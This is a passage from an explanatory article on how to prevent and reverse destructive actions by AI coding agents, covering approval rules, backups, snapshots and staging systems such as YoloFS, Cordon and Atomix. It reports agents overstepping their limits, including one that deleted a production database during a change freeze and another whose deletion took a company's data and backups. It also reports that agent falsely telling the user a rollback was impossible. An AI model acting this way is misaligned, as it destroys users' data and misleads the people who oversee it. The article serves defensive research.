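Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In one study, people missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering one prompt among dozens about somebody else's code. An engineer who gets one request a week about her own database would probably do better, though no published study has tested this.

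The approver's attention is limited, so only a few kinds of action should require it. An agent should ask a person before an action that nobody could easily undo and that affects something the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. This rule covers the colleague's checkpoints, virtual machines 5, 6 and 7, and the PocketOS volume. Irreversibility alone would be too broad a test, because the agent would also have to ask before deleting its own temporary files.

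Good evidence supports including the unnamed target in the rule. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of harness and model on 2,208 versions of 69 administration tasks. Among the runs in which the agent acted, 68% were safe when the request named its target exactly, but only 9% were safe with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents acted about as often on shared or live systems (64.0%) as on contained ones (65.5%), so users can't rely on them to be more careful when the stakes are higher. Most of the models were small or older ones, and newer models may ask more readily. The researchers recommend keeping a person involved in work on deployments, network traffic and capacity, where one change can affect everyone who uses the system.

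According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This makes long sessions practical, but asking which branch the user meant would often prevent a dangerous command. The classifier is also weakest when a command names a plausible but wrong target.

Some users already apply stricter controls to riskier actions. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro have rules that block recursive deletes outright. People at Nuro and the health company Garner Health also keep control of messages to colleagues, which they can't unsend.

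In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that requires approval for certain commands, even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that such rules match the command as written, so a rule for `git push` misses `git -C project push`, which does the same thing in another folder. Telling the agent "don't delete anything until I've looked" also makes the classifier block deletions, but only while that message is still in the record. A rule that blocks the command outright is firmer than either, and a service that requires its own confirmation before deleting a database works however the agent phrases the command.

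The prompt should contain the information the person needs to decide. `rm -rf /data/cache` looks routine, but most people would stop if they read "Delete a 15 GB folder that this session did not create, last changed ten minutes ago, with no backup found." The request should also go to the right person. Ana can approve deleting her own files, but only her colleague knows whether the training job still needs its checkpoints.

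## Can an agent's deletions be made reversible?

Permission rules and reviewers have to judge a command before it runs, whereas undo doesn't depend on correctly predicting what the command will do. After the agent runs it, someone can check what changed and restore any files that shouldn't have been deleted. This helps as much with a slip, such as a wrong value of `HOME`, as with a deletion the agent wrongly chose to make.

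*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. The simpler kinds of undo mostly fail because the record is incomplete.

### Bins and version control

Shell deletions normally bypass the recycle bin. A user can replace `rm` with a command that moves files there, but a Python script or a build tool will still delete them directly.

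Many harnesses have their own undo. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code Copilot could reverse only edits made with the harness's file tools. Gemini CLI and OpenCode kept a second, hidden Git repository, and Codex had no rollback. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the reports they studied, so an undo that covers only the file tools cannot reverse most of it.

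*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more thorough version in an agent called OpenDev. OpenDev saves a file's contents before each operation and also records the project folder in a separate Git repository at every step that changes files. Because that repository is outside the project, it remains intact if the agent wrecks the project's own `.git` folder. Files outside the project are still unprotected.

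Even inside the project, Git tracks only the files that someone has added, and people usually exclude large files and passwords. It also doesn't record changes that the agent makes to a database. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested this by stopping a task partway and starting a new agent from what the first had left. With a full snapshot of the machine, the new agent finished in four of five runs. With only the changes that Git had recorded, it finished in none, because the database was missing. The task was chosen to depend on a database, so Git would do better on ordinary code.

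Restoring an old version can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit one paragraph of a file and then had a second person edit a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the second person's edit every time. Merging the versions kept it, as long as the two edits did not overlap. In Git, when a colleague made a commit (a saved version) after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place.

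### Backups and a lost television series

A backup on another machine covers far more than Git does, but it is only as recent as the last copy, and it may not work. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, which was due to start a month later, because the finished edit had been lost. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, cites a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server, where it deleted the whole project and many hundreds of days of work.

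After an investigation, the broadcaster TV4 blamed human error and said no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Its programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, and the launch moved to 2027.

The backup should have made the edit recoverable, whoever deleted it. Neither account covers how the backup failed or whether anyone had tested it. A backup job can report success for months while it copies the wrong folder or writes files that nobody can open, and the only way to find out is to restore something from it. A practice restore of one finished episode would probably have revealed such a fault. The backup also needs to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, the hosting company kept backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent could delete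 both.

### Snapshots and delayed deletion

Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of a folder or a whole disk almost instantly, because they keep the old blocks of data and write later changes elsewhere instead of copying the data. An hourly snapshot would have saved most of the home directories that agents have deleted.

Zhong and colleagues object that such snapshots combine the changes of everyone who was using the disk, rather than covering only the agent's session, so rolling back the whole disk also discards what Ana wrote in the meantime. She can usually copy single files out of a snapshot instead, but she has to know which ones the agent damaged. Her existing disk probably also uses a different format, so she would have to move her data to a new one.

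Cloud services often hide a deleted file at once but erase it only weeks later, which is how one family got its photographs back from iCloud. Managed databases can have a similar safeguard. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent on Replit, a service for building software, deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data.

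The delay helps only if someone notices in time. In the study of 290 reports, about one user in ten noticed the harm late. An agent with broad enough rights may also be able to empty the service's bin or delete the snapshots.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent's commands and the real file system and covers the whole disk, not just the project. Its main idea is staging, which keeps the agent's changes from reaching the real files until the user accepts them.

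When the agent creates a file or opens an existing one for writing, YoloFS puts the new contents in a separate store. For each changed path, it keeps a map entry that either gives the contents' current location, in the store or elsewhere on the real disk, or records that the path no longer exists. The agent sees the files as the map describes them, so its changes appear to have taken effect. Renaming even a 50 GB file changes only the map.

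YoloFS records every change to the map, in order, in a journal. After each command, it adds a marker to the journal as a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. To return to an earlier state, YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal entries that led to that state. If a later command rewrites a file an earlier snapshot needs, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one.

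The abandoned entries remain after the agent goes back, so it can go forward again if the return was a mistake, and the user can later see what it tried. A ZFS rollback discards everything after the snapshot.

Access rules cover what staging can't reverse, mainly reading secrets. Each path can have one of five settings: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask only before writing. A folder's setting applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it, so Ana could make her home directory "ask" and her photographs read-only. She can also add rules as requests come up. YoloFS refuses rule changes and approvals that come from the agent's processes.

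Reading and writing with YoloFS were about as fast as on an ordinary Linux disk, and adding hundreds of snapshots did not slow them. OverlayFS, a comparison system built by stacking layers, could not handle more than about 50 snapshots. However, YoloFS works only on Linux, and many of the best-known losses happened on Windows and macOS.

### One deletion, from command to review

Suppose Ana asks an agent to run her project's cleanup script. The script is supposed to remove old build files, but a faulty line also deletes `results/march.csv`.

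1. The agent runs `sh tidy.sh`. The files are in the project, so YoloFS doesn't ask Ana anything.
2. The script deletes `results/march.csv`. YoloFS marks the path as absent in its map and notes in the journal where the contents were. The real file stays where it is.
3. The script ends. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent the list of changes, which includes the deleted results file.
4. If the agent recognises the mistake, it returns to the snapshot from before the command. The file reappears at once, because its contents never moved.
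5. If the agent doesn't recognise it, the deletion stays staged. At the end of the session, Ana sees the file in the list of changes and can commit them, abort the session or decide later.

If the user commits the agent's changes, YoloFS deletes the real file, and she needs a backup to get it back. If she aborts, she keeps the file but loses the agent's useful work too. She could also copy the original somewhere safe before committing.

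Anything Ana saved directly to the real disk during the session survives an abort, whereas restoring old copies could overwrite it. Committing is riskier if she and the agent have changed the same file. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use this, Zhong and colleagues wrote eleven small projects in which a routine command did hidden harm. A code checker deleted source files, for example, and a data migration emptied the tables it was meant to move. The agent could read the harmful script in some projects, but in others the harmful code was behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. The researchers did not tell the agent to look for damage.

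Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten of the eleven tasks. In the other, it took the program apart and asked the user before continuing. Codex asked the user to let each command run outside the sandbox but did not mention the harm, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight tasks. When a code checker deleted two files, Claude Code wrote that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the deletions. It caught damage even from programs it could not have read beforehand, which is the main advantage of checking a program's effects.

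The other three tasks were a deployment, an installation and a configuration repair. In each, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they looked like part of the job:

- The deployment script copied the source folder to a staging area and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion and took it for normal deployment.
- The installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults. The agent judged this safe and expected.
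- The repair tool reset two configuration files. The agent read both and decided that the changes were the repair.

A list of changes shows that `.env` is different, but not that the old version held the only copy of a password. The agent would need to know what the user valued, and lacking that same knowledge leads agents to delete unfamiliar folders. YoloFS still held the three changes for review, so nothing had been lost.

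The tests did not measure whether people would catch unwanted deletions. A person can read a list of five changed files, but in one of the speed tests, which built the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. Users who approve nearly every prompt may well approve a list that long without reading it, although putting deletions of older files at the top would help.

Eleven is also a small sample, and a result of eight out of eleven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 94%. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot.

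On the 112 routine file tasks described earlier, YoloFS did not lower Claude Code's success rate (99% with it, 98% without). Nearly all of the reduction in interruptions came from tasks inside the project, where interruptions fell from 0.8 per task to zero. For files outside the project, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

### Holding back messages as well as files

Two other systems from 2026 extend staging to actions outside the file system. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

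In the researchers' tests, an agent without protection carried out a forbidden action in all 45 risky tasks, and Cordon stopped all 45. Nine of those tasks involved mass deletion. In one, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the limit allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletion. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers wrote both the tasks and the rules. A limit on the number of files also wouldn't catch the deletion of a single irreplaceable file, which Cordon would then apply unless another rule caught it or a person had to approve it.

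*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by how they can be undone. It makes a hotel booking immediately and cancels it if a later step fails, but it holds an e-mail until the whole task succeeds. In the e-mail test, it sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 that should not have gone out.

In a test that made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly. A simpler method that returned to a saved checkpoint finished 16, so Atomix mainly helps with actions that a checkpoint can't undo. Someone must first classify every tool correctly, because an e-mail tool mislabelled as reversible would send its message immediately.

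YoloFS helps more with accidental deletion because it shows the agent the effects of each command while the agent can still try something else. Cordon and Atomix are better suited to work that involves both files and outside services.

### Why undo doesn't free space

All of these methods keep the old data somewhere, which is a problem when the agent deletes files to make room. In the earlier example, an agent needs 12 GB on a 100 GB disk with 3 GB free. Its temporary files take up 4 GB, and a colleague's checkpoints take up 15 GB. The table shows what happens to the disk, in gigabytes, with ordinary deletion and with YoloFS.

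| Action | Visible files | Kept for undo | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete the checkpoints normally | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| Delete the checkpoints in YoloFS | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Delete the temporary files normally | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| Delete the temporary files in YoloFS | 93 | 4 | 3 |

Deleting the checkpoints in YoloFS doesn't harm the colleague, but it doesn't help the agent either. As with a separate volume, an agent that doesn't understand this may delete more folders. Ana could still reverse all of those deletions, but she would have a long list to check.

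The temporary files are a bigger problem. Deleting them was the one step the agent could safely take by itself, but now it frees no space because earlier snapshots still include them. The plan to convert the dataset in three parts fails for the same reason. Each part produces 4 GB of intermediate data, and YoloFS would keep all 12 GB.

Changing files uses even more space. YoloFS copies a whole file when the agent first opens it for writing, and again after a snapshot. If the agent corrects one row of a 2 GB file, the free space drops from 3 GB to 1 GB, and a second correction in the next command fails for lack of space. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, another file system for agents that also copies whole files, and argues that this is acceptable for the small and medium files agents usually edit. ZFS and Btrfs store only the changed blocks, so correcting the 2 GB file would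 use much less space.

If the disk has no room for the undo copy, the system should refuse the change. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as restorable only once the system has confirmed that it saved the earlier state. In their tests, the system withheld the edit whenever saving failed. A system that skipped the copy could not undo the change, and an agent is most likely to need an undo when the disk is full.

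### Finding room for undo

Ana could reserve part of the disk for undo. With a 20 GB reserve, the system could move the 15 GB folder there and free 15 GB for the agent. But Ana's disk holds 97 GB, so she would first have to move 20 GB elsewhere to create the reserve and still have 3 GB free. If she had 20 GB to spare, the agent could have used it for the conversion. It makes more sense to keep a smaller reserve for copies of changed files, so that undo doesn't stop working halfway through a task.

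Using a second disk works better. Moving the checkpoints to it at 150 MB a second takes 100 seconds and leaves 18 GB free on the main disk, but it is simpler to write the agent's new files directly to the second disk. YoloFS keeps its store in a directory on the file system it protects, so its developers would have to change the store's location. The finished output must also fit on the main disk when Ana commits it.

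Expiry dates stop the undo data from growing forever. If agents add 2 GB a day, keeping it for a week takes 14 GB and a month takes 60 GB. But expiry doesn't help an agent that needs space before the data expires. Erasing the oldest data whenever the disk fills up would be dangerous, because an agent could then destroy the colleague's checkpoints by deleting them and continuing to write. The colleague might not look for them until the training job crashed.

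Protecting different files for different periods would solve much of this. The agent's own temporary files could lose their protection as soon as it deletes them, while files that existed before the session keep theirs. YoloFS's journal already distinguishes the two by recording whether a path had any contents before the agent wrote to it. With this rule, the agent in the example gets its 7 GB and can convert the dataset in three parts. It can no longer return to a snapshot that depends on the temporary files, but it can usually produce them again.

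That leaves cases where the agent needs the space that a colleague's files occupy. Freeing the space means the deletion can't be undone, so the colleague has to confirm the final deletion, and the agent should state in its request that it will be permanent.

### What undo can't reach

An agent can do a lot of harm without changing a file on the disk. The request that deleted PocketOS's database went to another company's server, so YoloFS would not have staged it. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that connect agents to browsers, databases, payment systems and other services. Of the 203 that change anything, they provisionally labelled 115 irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, he disagreed with half, nearly always because he thought the action was harder to reverse than labelled, so the true number may be higher.

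If an agent uploads a secret, deleting the upload doesn't help once someone has read it. If the secret is a password, the owner can change it to prevent later use, but anyone who has already used it keeps whatever they copied. Rules therefore have to block access to the secret before the agent can upload it.

A sent message is similar, though an outbox can hold it for a while. The agent can't get a real reply until the message goes out. Atomix reports the message to the agent as queued, and the agent has to stop there if its next step depends on the reply.

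Undoing an agent's changes can cause new damage outside the machine. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, makes a mistake in its files and restores a snapshot from before the payment. The money is gone, but the restored files have no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns of this problem and found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback.

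*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem, in which an outside service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. Agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 47% of the time, and simply retrying repeated the action in 53% of runs. The main test used two small Llama models, but larger commercial models also did worse at recovering than at completing tasks normally. One remedy is to give each request a unique number, so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This worked perfectly where the service supported it, but that was the case for only three of the twelve tasks.

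Work that exists only in memory can also be impossible to recover. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

A stopped job also loses the data it held in memory. If an agent kills the colleague's training job five hours after its last checkpoint, those five hours of computing are lost, even if every file on the disk is intact. The colleague can restart from the checkpoint unless the agent has deleted it.
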